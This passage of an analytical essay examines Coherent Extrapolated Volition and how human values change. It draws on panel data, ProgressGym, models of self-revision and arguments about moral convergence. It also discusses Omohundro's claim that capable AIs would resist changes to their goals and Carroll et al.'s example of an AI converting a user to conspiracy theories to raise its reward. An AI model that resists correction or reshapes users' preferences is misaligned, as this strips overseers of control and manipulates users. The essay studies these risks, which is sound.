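α and β describe the overall level of the answers and how strongly earlier answers predict later ones, and φ is the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. If people update their views, the more recent answer contains everything useful in the older one, and φ is close to 1. If people have a fixed view and noisy answers, both earlier answers are equally informative, and φ is close to one half. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Lasting changes were more common among younger adults, and in public behavior, such as going to church, than in private attitudes.

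A year later, Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalyzed the same questions with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. They treated each question in each group of respondents as a separate case, 536 in all. Settled views explained the answers better in 71% of cases, updating explained them better in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Only three questions showed updating in every group: whether people read a newspaper, go to bars, or keep a gun at home. Gun ownership is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the home until its owner gets rid of it.

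This is good evidence that most year-to-year changes in what adults report are not the start of a new set of values, but it is much weaker evidence about change over fifty years. Suppose the yearly chance of switching is only 1%. Ignoring noise, agreement between answers four years apart would be 96%, and a survey could easily miss the change. After fifty years, agreement would be down to 68%. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that lasting change may be too rare for their samples to detect, and that settled opinions could still shift if circumstances did. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that their conclusion conflicts with growing evidence from longer-running panels, in which people's attitudes and values do change after major life transitions.

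Whole societies change more than these individuals seem to. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. If most adults keep the views they formed when young, much of this kind of change must come from younger people replacing older people who die. CEV starts from the people alive today, so Yudkowsky's thought experiment of letting someone grow up for another fifty years might reproduce the stability of individuals and miss the changes that come from new people growing up differently. He could answer that CEV also gives people knowledge and arguments they would never encounter in ordinary life. Surveys provide little evidence about how people would respond to that, so stability in ordinary life does not show that extrapolated values would be equally stable.

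### When early accidents decide the end point

A process can settle and still be impossible to predict from the start. Suppose a bag holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. The proportion of red balls can change a lot at first, but later it hardly moves. Before the first draw, every final proportion from none to all is equally likely. If the first ball drawn is red, the expected final proportion of red rises from one half to two thirds, but once the bag holds 51 balls of each color, drawing another red raises it by only about half a percentage point.

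People's values may sometimes develop like the bag, which never loses the effect of the first few draws. If Ines happens to make friends in a religious community, she will hear more of its arguments, meet more of its members and perhaps marry one. A different first friend could have led her elsewhere, and in either case she would be settled and content by forty. This is *path dependence*: where a process ends depends on the order or accidents of its steps. The switching Ines, by contrast, gradually loses every trace of where she started. For long-range extrapolation to work, each possible future must settle down, and the different paths must also lead to roughly the same place.

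Yudkowsky expected that CEV itself might be path-dependent, because different reasonable definitions of volition could lead to different final definitions, each approving of itself. He added that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might have a huge effect on the future of humanity, and he accepted this as long as people ended up somewhere good. This is a fair reply if all the end points are good, since we can help someone without predicting which of two happy lives she will lead. It is less reassuring if some end points are terrible, or if whoever controls the first few steps can choose among them. An AI that talks to people while their views are still forming changes which end points they are likely to reach.

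### Learning from nine centuries of change

Historical texts offer another way to test whether anyone can predict changes in values. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. They trained copies of two sizes of Llama 3, an open language model, on the writing of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, which gave them eighteen models to stand in for the people of those times. To compare the models' values, they asked each one more than 5,000 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews and reduced its answers to nineteen numbers.

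An AI system then received the simulated preferences of one century after another. In one test it had to keep up with the current century's values, and in another it had to come close to the values of later centuries. A third test also let the AI's output influence the simulated people. Some methods simply trained the AI on the latest preferences. Others first projected the preferences forward, either with a simple (first-order) formula that looked one century ahead or with a more elaborate (second-order) formula that looked two centuries ahead. Qiu and colleagues combined each approach with two standard ways of training on preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). These are the best scores on the test of anticipating later values:

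| Method | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest preferences | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Simple projection | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| More elaborate projection | 29.5 | 30.1 |

A method that made no forecast scored highest. Projection improved results with RLHF but slightly worsened them with DPO, and the simple projection was never the best method on any test. Qiu and colleagues took this as a warning against trusting intuition about moral progress, though they called the results exploratory and far from conclusive. Some RLHF scores were low because training had damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, a problem unrelated to predicting values.

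The scores should be read cautiously for other reasons too. Nine centuries provide very few steps for learning a trend, nearly all the text is in English, and the researchers found that their models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Every model also began as Llama 3, which was trained on modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model contained information about later centuries. The experiment shows that researchers can set up such a test, but it is not yet evidence either way on whether long-range moral change is predictable.

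Qiu and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming any particular direction for moral progress, so their tests of anticipation score agreement with later centuries more highly, whatever those centuries valued. Under that rule, a century that returned to slavery would count as progress over the one before it. If values are not better just because they came later, even a perfect forecast would not show whose values an AI should follow.

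### Which self should decide

Yudkowsky's example of an American of 1800 who is shocked by the America of 2000 shows how awkward the choice is. CEV gives considerable authority to future judgments. Yudkowsky writes, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." But many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage, just as later Americans are horrified by slavery. Anyone who sides with the later group needs a reason beyond the fact that they came later. One good reason is that later Americans knew more and had listened to people their ancestors refused to hear. That reason does not apply to a society that changed its mind under censorship. Deciding which changes of mind carry authority is much like choosing an idealization, with history in place of the idealizing procedure.

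The problem is just as hard within one life. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example that the British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in 1984, adding an AI assistant. A young man, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. He never gets around to it, although his assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it. The assistant can either help the present Derek and make the later one miserable, or protect the later one and thwart the present one's greatest ambition, and neither Derek is misinformed.

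The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that a person in this position should take a weighted average of what their different selves want. With one present and one future self, this is

U = w₀U₀ + w₁U₁

where the weights w₀ and w₁ add up to 1. Simon Goldstein, another philosopher, illustrates the proposal with a machine that values only paperclips and has already made 500. It can keep its values and make 500 more, which both its present and its future self would rate at 1,000. Or it can switch to valuing staples at ten points each and make 500 of those. Its present self rates that outcome at 500 and its future self at 5,000. With equal weights the average is 2,750, so the machine should switch.

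A human being who followed this rule would have a reason to become whoever is easiest to please. Pettigrew saw the difficulty. With equal weights, people might have to choose whichever career would best teach them to value what it offered. His remedy is to give a future self less weight the more its values differ from the present ones. In Goldstein's example, the machine stops wanting to switch once the staple-lover's weight falls below one ninth, because then

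(8/9) × 500 + (1/9) × 5,000 = 1,000

The remedy resembles Yudkowsky's rule that distance should weaken an instruction, and it has a similar drawback. An American of 1800 who discounted future selves in proportion to their strangeness would have given very little weight to one who accepted interracial marriage. Pettigrew's method also needs a common scale for comparing the selves. If the future machine had scored each staple at one point, the average would have been 500 and the machine would have kept its paperclips, even though the staples were the same.

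### When the AI changes the person who judges it

So far the AI has only had to predict how someone will change. Carroll and colleagues add that its own actions may cause the change. At each step t, their model contains a state of the world, s, and a state of the person's mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI takes an action a, and this affects both what happens in the world and what the person becomes:

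T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

T gives the probability of each next pair of states. The person's reward function, R_θ, depends on their state of mind, θ, so the same action can be bad under one θ and good under another. If no policy is best under every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*, and the model doesn't determine which policy is right.

Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it stops, he goes back to his old self. The first showing scores −100, because the original Bob judges it. Each later one scores +100, because by then the new Bob is the judge. Over H steps the total is

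−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

Taking the score for leaving him alone as 0, it pays to convert Bob as soon as the interaction lasts more than two steps. An AI need not have any interest in conspiracies to do this. It only has to add up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, which is roughly what a recommendation system does when a company trains it to maximize clicks over time. The remedy seems to be to choose a better judge, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do so, including these:

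| Whose judgment counts | What the AI does with Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | It converts him if there are more than two steps. |
| Bob as he is at the end | It converts him even if there is only one step. |
| Bob as he is at the start | It leaves him alone, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist it would keep him one. |
| One state of mind that somebody has chosen as correct | It depends on the choice. |
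| Every Bob he could become, each with a veto | It does nothing. |

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences gains nothing by making that person easier to please, which makes this approach look safest. But it can lock in what the person wanted when the AI first learned their preferences, even after they have thought better of it. It also doesn't reliably prevent the AI from influencing them. An AI that served Derek's initial preferences would push him into becoming a poet, and he would then reject those preferences.

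The last row of the table is a version of Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The AI may act only if every state of mind that the person could reach rates the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ. Influence is allowed as long as nobody the person might become would object to it. This would protect Bob well. It would also rule out a good deal of education and therapy, because a single possible self who resented the result could block them. Yudkowsky's vetoes are less strict, since they weaken as selves grow more distant.

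Carroll and colleagues place CEV in the fourth row, among proposals that treat one state of mind as correct. They object that someone has to choose that state of mind, and that an AI serving it may still lead the real person away from it. The classification is a little unfair to CEV, which tries to derive the choice from people's own wishes. Their model also covers only states of mind that a person could reach, and an idealized self may not be one of them. Extending the model would still leave a choice to make. Suppose the example involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, with a pupil who hates the first lesson and loves the rest. The equations would be the same, but most people would want the AI to carry on.

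A fully informed Bob would see that the conspiracy theories were false and would not want anyone to convert him to them, so more knowledge could resolve his case. It would not resolve Derek's, because he already knows that poetry may not make him happy and wants to be a poet anyway.

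## When people can redesign their own minds

Derek's dilemma would disappear if he could redesign his own mind. Suppose a pill would make him love the life of a poet and also make him glad to have taken it. He would achieve his present ambition and enjoy the result. But a second pill would make him love bookkeeping, and he would be equally glad to have taken that one. If an AI asked him afterward whether the change was a good idea, he would say yes in either case, so his answer would not help the AI choose between the pills.

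A person whose values change in the ordinary way keeps more of what they need to judge the change. Someone who tires of poetry over twenty years keeps most of their other values, remembers what poetry used to mean to them, and has friends who remember it too. A pill can remove the very attitude that would have made a person object, so they assess the change with judgment that the pill has also altered.

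Later approval is evidence for a change only if it is more likely after a good change than after a bad one. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the change was good, after hearing approval = odds before × P(approval | good change) / P(approval | bad change)

Suppose people who move to a new city are glad of it 90% of the time when the move was good for them and 30% of the time when it was bad. Hearing that someone is glad triples the odds that the move was good, which raises the probability from 50% to 75% if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. With Derek's pills, the chance that he will be glad is 100% whether they are good or bad for him, so his gladness doesn't change the odds.

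### Why agents protect their present goals

Before he takes either pill, Derek can still judge them by attitudes that neither has touched. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently capable AI systems would judge changes to themselves in this way, and would therefore protect their utility functions from modification. An agent that now has the utility function U accepts a change to its goals only if

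E[U | change] > E[U | no change]

An agent deciding whether to change its utility function compares keeping it with changing it by using U, the function it has now. After the change, the agent would pursue something else, so it would usually achieve less of what U measures.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Goldstein's paperclip machine had reason to switch to staples only because Pettigrew's rule counted the values of its future self, whereas the chess robot judges the change only by its present goal.

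In a 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described three exceptions to the argument. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored function equals zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. And an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and letting them see that desire. He later added agents under pressure, such as one so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products.

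People sometimes reason like the chess robot. In a forum post, erratio imagines a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi without changing any of his other values. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want his future self to do things he now abhors. The post also describes Charlie, who is depressed and refuses a cure on the same grounds. Most people would applaud Gandhi and worry about Charlie, but both men are protecting their present goals, so the argument applies equally to both.

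People also knowingly do things that will change their values, such as going to university or having children. This is compatible with Omohundro's argument if their present goals include wishes about what sort of person to become. Fred hopes to be free of hatred, so losing it would serve one of his present goals. A chess robot has no such wish, whereas people's wishes about themselves are often vague and conflicting, so present goals are a much less definite standard for Fred than for the robot.

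### Short steps and long chains

CEV begins from the same standard, since it counts only the desires that the present self wants counted. It would allow Derek the poetry pill, which fits his ambition, but not the bookkeeping pill. Later selves then choose the later steps, while the AI tracks how far they have moved from the present self. Yudkowsky compared this to climbing a mountain "from the foothills of your current self".

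He gave later selves a veto over changes they would regret, but the veto is useless against a pill that makes people glad they took it, because the pill leaves no later self who regrets the change.

Short steps have a different weakness, which is that each version of a person can agree to the next change and the result can still be someone the original would have done almost anything to avoid becoming. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Gandhi again refuses the murder pill, even for a million dollars. He is then offered the same sum for a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He accepts, because he would still be about as peaceful as before and could give the money to charity, perhaps saving lives. Suppose every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a version up to five points less reluctant than himself. The original would stop at 95%, but the Gandhi at 95% decides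 about the sixth pill, and he is comfortable with 90%. After a hundred pills, Gandhi has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to murder.

Counting the accumulated distance can stop this, provided that someone measures from the original Gandhi, because a Gandhi already at 50% would consider 45% close to his current self. The limit could apply either to the total distance traveled or to the difference between a person's first and latest selves. If a woman becomes three points more cautious and later three points less, she has traveled six points and ended up where she began. A limit on the total might stop her from experimenting at all, while a limit on the difference would let her wander a long way as long as she came back. Yudkowsky defines distance as how hard a wish would be to explain to the present self, which favors measuring the difference. But this definition becomes hard to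 apply where it matters most, since the present self would not understand the explanation.

The original Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or hand his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The second arrangement is stronger because the friend has not taken any pills. Yudkowsky thought humanity might make a similar commitment. He guessed that whatever replaced the initial dynamic would have a built-in bill of rights, which might bind every later system even if people changed their minds. He would not write one into the initial dynamic himself, because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. A bill of rights written too early would preserve those mistakes too.

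Gandhi's chain is easy to condemn because it ends in murder. *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a chain that is harder to condemn, in which someone begins by wanting to be more altruistic. Over seven steps, his concern spreads to all sentient creatures, then to all living things, and finally to everything, including rocks, with fatal results. The early steps resemble changes that most people now regard as moral progress, and a person taking them could not rely on feeling corrupted to know when to stop.

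### A model of repeated self-revision

A very simple model shows how much can depend on where such a chain begins. Let x be the weight a person gives one value, such as loyalty, against a rival value, such as honesty. At 0 they care only about honesty and at 1 only about loyalty. Each time they revise their own mind, the weight changes to

x′ = x + x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

The last factor is positive when x is above one half and negative when it is below, so the value with more weight gains weight. This rule also results if the person consults themselves in three different moods, favors loyalty with probability x in each, and sets the new weight to the chance that they favor it in at least two. That chance is 3x²(1 − x) + x³, which is the same formula rearranged.

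| Revisions | Start at 0.49 | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.466 | 0.534 | 0.997 |
| 6 | 0.388 | 0.612 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.168 | 0.832 | 1.000 |
| 12 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Two people who are indistinguishable at the start end up with opposite values. Near one half, each revision multiplies the distance from one half by about 1.5. Starting ten times closer to one half delays the split by about six revisions but does not prevent it. This process involves no chance, unlike the bag of colored balls, where chance determined the early draws. An AI could know the rule perfectly and still predict the wrong end point because it had measured 0.49 as 0.51.

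Each revision in the table changes the weight by less than 0.1. If every self is comfortable with changes that small, each self approves the step it takes. A person who ends at 0 or 1 sees no reason to revise further. Asking either person whether the process went well would not reveal the small difference in starting weight that decided the outcome. Anyone who could shift the starting weight by 0.02, perhaps in one well-timed conversation, could choose the result for people who start near the middle.

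Most people may not start near the middle, though. If starting weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the AI's measurements are off by at most 0.02, it can get the direction wrong for at most 4% of people. Even if it made a larger error and read a weight of 0.80 as 0.75, it would still correctly predict that the weight will end at 1. But a person has many values, and with 50 independent ones of this kind, the chance that at least one starts within 0.02 of the middle is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%.

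The result also depends on the sign of the last term. If people tend to restore a neglected value, the rule becomes

x′ = x − x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

Now each revision roughly halves a small distance from the middle, so starting values of 0.49 and 0.51 both end at 0.50, and measurement errors fade. Nobody knows which rule, if either, describes people who can edit their own minds. Learning that would matter more than measuring their present values to another decimal place.

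Yudkowsky wrote that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different self-approving end points, or might all lead to essentially the same one. He was discussing procedures for extrapolation, while the model concerns one person's values, but in both cases self-approval cannot show that the process reached the right end point.

Convergence also has a drawback, because it can erase the differences between people's original values. In the balancing version of the model, almost everyone ends at one half, however much they first cared about loyalty. Armstrong warned that if extrapolation has only a few end points, they may reflect the procedure more than the people it started from. He imagined a process with ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand end points, and concluded that it would clearly be flawed. A reader objected that most searches for a good solution have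 far fewer acceptable answers than starting points. That objection is fair if something besides the procedure makes those answers good, such as facts that everyone was missing, but nothing in the balancing model does.

### Telling growth from drift

If the AI cannot rely on the values a person would end up with, it needs to judge the changes that lead to them. *Moral growth* is change that improves a person's values, and *value drift* is change that replaces them without improving them. The next table applies five possible tests to four cases. Most people would think a good test should block the changes in the first two cases and allow the others. In the last case, a bigot would lose his prejudice if he learned more about the people he despises.

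| Test | Murder pill | Hundred small pills | Charlie's cure | The bigot learns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last self approves | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Each self approves the next step | Blocks | Allows | Blocks | Allows, if he changes gradually |
| The first self approves the end result | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| The change comes from facts or arguments | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
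| The total distance stays within a limit | Blocks | Blocks after the limit | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit |

The most cautious option is to let the person's original self veto the end result. In the discussion of Armstrong's chain, one reader proposed that the AI should refuse even a harmless first step if the person would object to where it leads. The same reader recognized that a deeply racist person would then never accept a version of his values without the racism. Another reader imagined an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for Black people because the same reasons would later support rights for women. This man correctly predicts where the reasoning leads, and his mistake is being horrified by it.

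A third reader compared the veto to children who learn that they will one day care more about work and less about play, and look for a way to prevent it. But the children may have a point. Someone replied that adults mostly care about work because they have to, and that people with every advantage of maturity might sensibly choose as much play as possible. Armstrong wrote that he and his colleagues had discussed whether it would be right to allow beings with an adult's intelligence and a child's preferences. Yudkowsky similarly left open whether a wise adult should be free to return to the psychology of a six-year-old. Becoming an adult combines learning with changes in biology and circumstances, and only the learning seems clearly to count as growth.

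That is an argument for the fourth test, which does best in the table and is close to Arbital's proposal. It blocks the pills because they give Gandhi no reason to view murder more favorably. But it also blocks Charlie's cure, which works on his brain without giving him an argument. Arbital's proposal also allows changes that come from better self-understanding, so Charlie might want the cure once he sees that his refusal is a symptom. This helps only if the depression is something that has happened to Charlie. If he regards it as a clear view of the world, he could still refuse the cure after understanding himself better.

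Learning facts can also change people in ways the facts don't justify. Nobody can take in everything an AI knows, so the AI has to choose what to tell them and in what order, and a hundred heartwarming stories about one group might make someone care more about that group than about others who deserve it equally. The AI could try many orders and keep only the changes that occur in nearly all of them. This would filter out changes that depend on chance exposure to a particular anecdote, but not biases that occur in every order, such as people's tendency to be moved more by vivid suffering than by statistics.

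The first and last selves could also debate the change, which would stand only if the first self were persuaded. This seems right for the murderous Gandhi, who could say nothing to persuade the original. But a much more intelligent last self might win by something close to hypnosis, and might sincerely regard that as the most efficient way to communicate. If the two selves also disagree about what counts as a fair argument, someone has to choose the rules for them.

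Yudkowsky argued for a test in a reply to Armstrong, using a short imaginary dialogue. A programmer shows the AI the seven steps as an example of how CEV should not work, and the AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. Readers disagreed about which step it was. One chose the first, saying "more altruism" was too vague to preserve anybody's values, and another chose the last, saying only the earlier steps had reasons behind them. In a third reader's continuation of the dialogue, the programmer admits that he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter, and the AI asks him for a rule for telling which upgrades are safe.

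Limiting the distance avoids this regress because it needs no theory of what growth is. One suggestion was to allow only two or three steps at first and let the resulting self raise or lower the number. The limit is arbitrary and would hold back good changes as well as bad ones. Letting each new self raise the limit would also bring back Gandhi's chain, only more slowly, unless someone outside the chain had to agree. Still, Yudkowsky's one piece of advice to a humanity able to remake itself was to "take it sloooow", and delay has some value when people can watch the consequences and turn back.

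### An AI that must keep its own target

The AI that carries out the extrapolation may also be rewriting itself, and it must not change its own goal the way the pills change Gandhi's values. In the talk, Omohundro stressed that the stakes of each rewrite are high because its effects last forever, whether it improves an algorithm or subtly changes the goal. If every rewrite had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of altering the goal, the goal would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites unchanged. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk per rewrite would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

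Yudkowsky thought in 2004 that keeping a well-specified target through self-modification was fairly straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was designing a framework for such a target that would not automatically wipe out humanity. Later work made keeping the target look harder too. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that demanded such a proof before trusting a successor therefore could not approve one that reasoned in the same system, let alone a stronger one. A reader of Armstrong's post noticed that the programmer who needs a rule for safe upgrades is in a similar position.

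CEV requires more than keeping the AI's goal fixed. The AI must keep asking what people would want, let the answer change, and be willing to replace its whole procedure if that is the answer. A chess robot that defends its utility function against everyone would have a stable goal, but it wouldn't allow these changes.

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for early signs of these pressures in language models in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They call a property of an AI *reflectively stable* if the AI would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. They worried that an AI that learns to reconsider failing plans during long tasks might reconsider more than anyone intended, including the high-level goals that kept it safe, and drop those goals.

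In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date, to solve quadratic equations by factoring, choosing equations for which that method would fail. They interrupted at intervals to ask whether the model should change its method. GPT-4 tended to change methods at about the point where it answered that it should. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The result is fairly fragile, because different wordings of the question gave substantially different answers and the researchers had no good way to choose among them.

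In another experiment, the models chose between pairs of cards from Dominion, a card game in which players build a deck, and the researchers searched the choices for circles like the diner's preferences about pizza. GPT-4 had far fewer circles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed one out and asked whether to keep it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. Lucassen and colleagues suggested that more capable models might be approaching either a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them or preferences that the models would defend against correction.

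Choices between playing cards are weak evidence about either. Making circular preferences consistent also doesn't guarantee that a goal is preserved. The diner can become consistent by reversing any one of the three pizza preferences, but each reversal makes a different topping the favorite.

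## Combining the extrapolated wishes of many people

A group can have circular preferences even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three friends are ordering one pizza. Ana likes onions best, then pineapple, then mushrooms. Ben's order is pineapple, mushrooms, onions, and Chloe's is mushrooms, onions, pineapple. Two of the three prefer onions to pineapple, two prefer pineapple to mushrooms, and two prefer mushrooms to onions. Their majority votes therefore form the same circle as the lone diner's choices. Better self-knowledge wouldn't help, because none of the friends is mistaken about anything.

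CEV doesn't have to choose the topping, because it acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, as with the three friends' wish for a pizza that isn't poisoned. How much CEV can do therefore depends on how much people would agree about after extrapolation. Sometimes a helper has to bring something even though people disagree. In an example from Arbital, two people want juice and a helper can carry only one kind. The helper should look for a juice that both like. If there isn't one, the helper should look for a juice that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flip a coin to decide who gets their preference. This is reasonable for juice because the person who loses the coin flip gives up very little.

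### Reasons to expect agreement

Yudkowsky thought that many disagreements would disappear under extrapolation. Two people may disagree because they guessed differently about a fact, and would agree once both knew it. Or one of them may have found a poor solution and would see a better one with more thought. Other disputes come from impulses that would matter less if people were more as they wished to be. Still others come from impulses that people would want the AI to ignore, as Fred would presumably want it to ignore his hatred.

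He also argued that goodwill adds up across people in a way that hatred does not. The wishes of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hated each other largely cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everybody well, so their wishes reinforce each other, like the light in a laser. Hatred cancels out when groups hate each other, but several groups can hate the same small minority, and then their wishes add up too. CEV would have to rely on extrapolation to weaken the shared hatred, or on the minority's opposition to block it.

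Religion is a harder case. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* includes an argument that the extrapolated wishes of a Catholic and a utilitarian who cares only about happiness would not conflict, even though their ideal worlds are very different. The argument is that Catholicism is false, so a Catholic who thought clearly enough would stop believing it. A Catholic could equally expect the utilitarian to convert, so both could accept CEV while expecting to be proved right.

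Arbital treats this as one of CEV's main attractions and compares it to a dispute between two scientists whose estimates of an electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program an AI with their own estimate, and neither would be satisfied with a figure in between. But both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence by rules they agree on, especially before they know its answer. The comparison is weaker for values because the electron has a mass to discover, but there may be no corresponding fact about how people should live.

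Yudkowsky insisted that the AI must not create agreement by replacing the question of what humanity wants with an easier one. An AI that averaged the Catholic's ideal world with the utilitarian's might produce a definite plan that neither of them would have asked for.

### Reasons to expect lasting disagreement

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in detail against expecting people to agree. They think that even under reasonably good conditions, most people with power are unlikely to both come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

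Much of today's agreement is about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfying desires matters can both value good health. With better technology, each could pursue their own ideal more directly. The first might want a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider nearly worthless. People also agree because they conform to those around them. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. That agreement is genuine, but it is poor evidence that people would agree if they were left to reflect freely.

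Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same place are still close together after 10 meters, even if they walk in different directions, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse think humanity has walked only the first 10 meters so far.

A reader called OscarD, responding to MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum summary of *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), suggested modeling reflection as a random walk. The expected distance between two walkers then grows with the square root of time, so they keep drifting apart, but more slowly than if they walked in straight lines. For example, a hundred miles is about 16,000 times as far as 10 meters. If two people walked in straight lines, the gap between them would be 16,000 times as wide after a hundred miles as after 10 meters, but if they wandered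 at random, it would be only about 127 times as wide on average.

This assumes that the walkers ignore each other. Suppose instead that two people's views lie along a line. In each round, each person's view moves at random with a standard deviation of one unit, and then they talk and close a tenth of the gap between them. If V is the variance of the gap, the next round's variance is

V′ = 0.9² × (V + 2)

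The average squared gap settles at about 8.5, so the typical gap stays around 2.9 units however long they continue. Without the conversations, the typical gap would be 14 units after 100 rounds and 141 after 10,000. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the AI extrapolates people together, as in the 2004 version of CEV, or one at a time. But the two people in the model still drift, now as a pair, and their closeness doesn't show that they have reached good values. The conversations could also exert the kind of pressure that changed Mormon doctrine.

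Forethought also argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are moral facts independent of what people think. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people would avoid learning it, or learn it and not care. If there are not, little would lead different people to the same conclusions when they reflect. Even two people who became utilitarians and cared only about pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. People can also reflect differently, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition compared with simple principles.

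Suppose there are 20 open questions of this kind, and two people have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each. The chance that they agree on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, but on average they agree on 18. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether humanity will reach one of the best possible futures, and they argue that a few mistakes could lose most of its value. CEV, however, could act on the 18 points of agreement and leave the other two questions open. Their argument therefore counts much more against CEV as a design for an ideal civilization than against CEV as emergency first aid. Agreement among eight billion people is still a much stricter condition than agreement between two.

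The essay more directly criticizes the idea that humans would converge with one another while aliens and AIs would not. CEV's supporters hope for something close to this, since they rely on human minds to supply the standard. Forethought finds human-only convergence less plausible than either very little convergence or convergence among many kinds of mind. Shared human preferences seem too vague to pick out one narrow target, and anything strong enough to do so, such as an overwhelmingly good argument, would probably persuade other minds too.

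Some of the other doubts in Forethought's essay apply less to CEV. Forethought suggests that people might not follow their own reflective judgment. For example, a person buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that after endless reflection they would give the money to strangers, and buy the present anyway. Under CEV, the AI acts on that reflective judgment whether or not the person would do so today. This avoids the problem of motivation but overrides people's reluctance, unless the AI counts the reluctance as part of what they want.

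OscarD was more hopeful about moral progress. As people become richer, happier and wiser, they may have more energy to think about ethics, and the few who look for moral truth could gradually influence everyone else. Moorhouse replied that very rich people still have other things to do with their free time, and that the most persuasive ideas may not be the true ones. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. OscarD answered that even if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated, the people looking for truth would still push the rest somewhat toward it. If there is no moral truth to find, a persistent minority could still bring everyone to agree, but only on its own preferences.

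In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), a reader questioned whether anyone should aim for a target as narrow as a near-best future, which the essay compares to a small island that a ship might miss. The reader thought of society as the ship, drifting through better and worse waters, and suggested improving it so that it reliably moves toward the better ones. Moorhouse acknowledged in the same thread that a future with only a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value could still be wildly better than the world today. A modest version of CEV would fit the reader's view, since it would prevent disasters and leave people to find their own way.

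### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree may still be able to give each other most of what they want. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of world, while a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. By each group's standards, the result would be nearly as good as having everything. An AI that arranged such trades could do much more than one that acted only on shared wishes.

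Trade works best between people who want different things. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, they have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Trade works poorly between people who always want more of the same resources. Someone who wants to collect as many galaxies as possible loses something with every galaxy they trade away. As people become extremely rich, they may satisfy their modest wishes and be left mainly with wishes for ever more resources.

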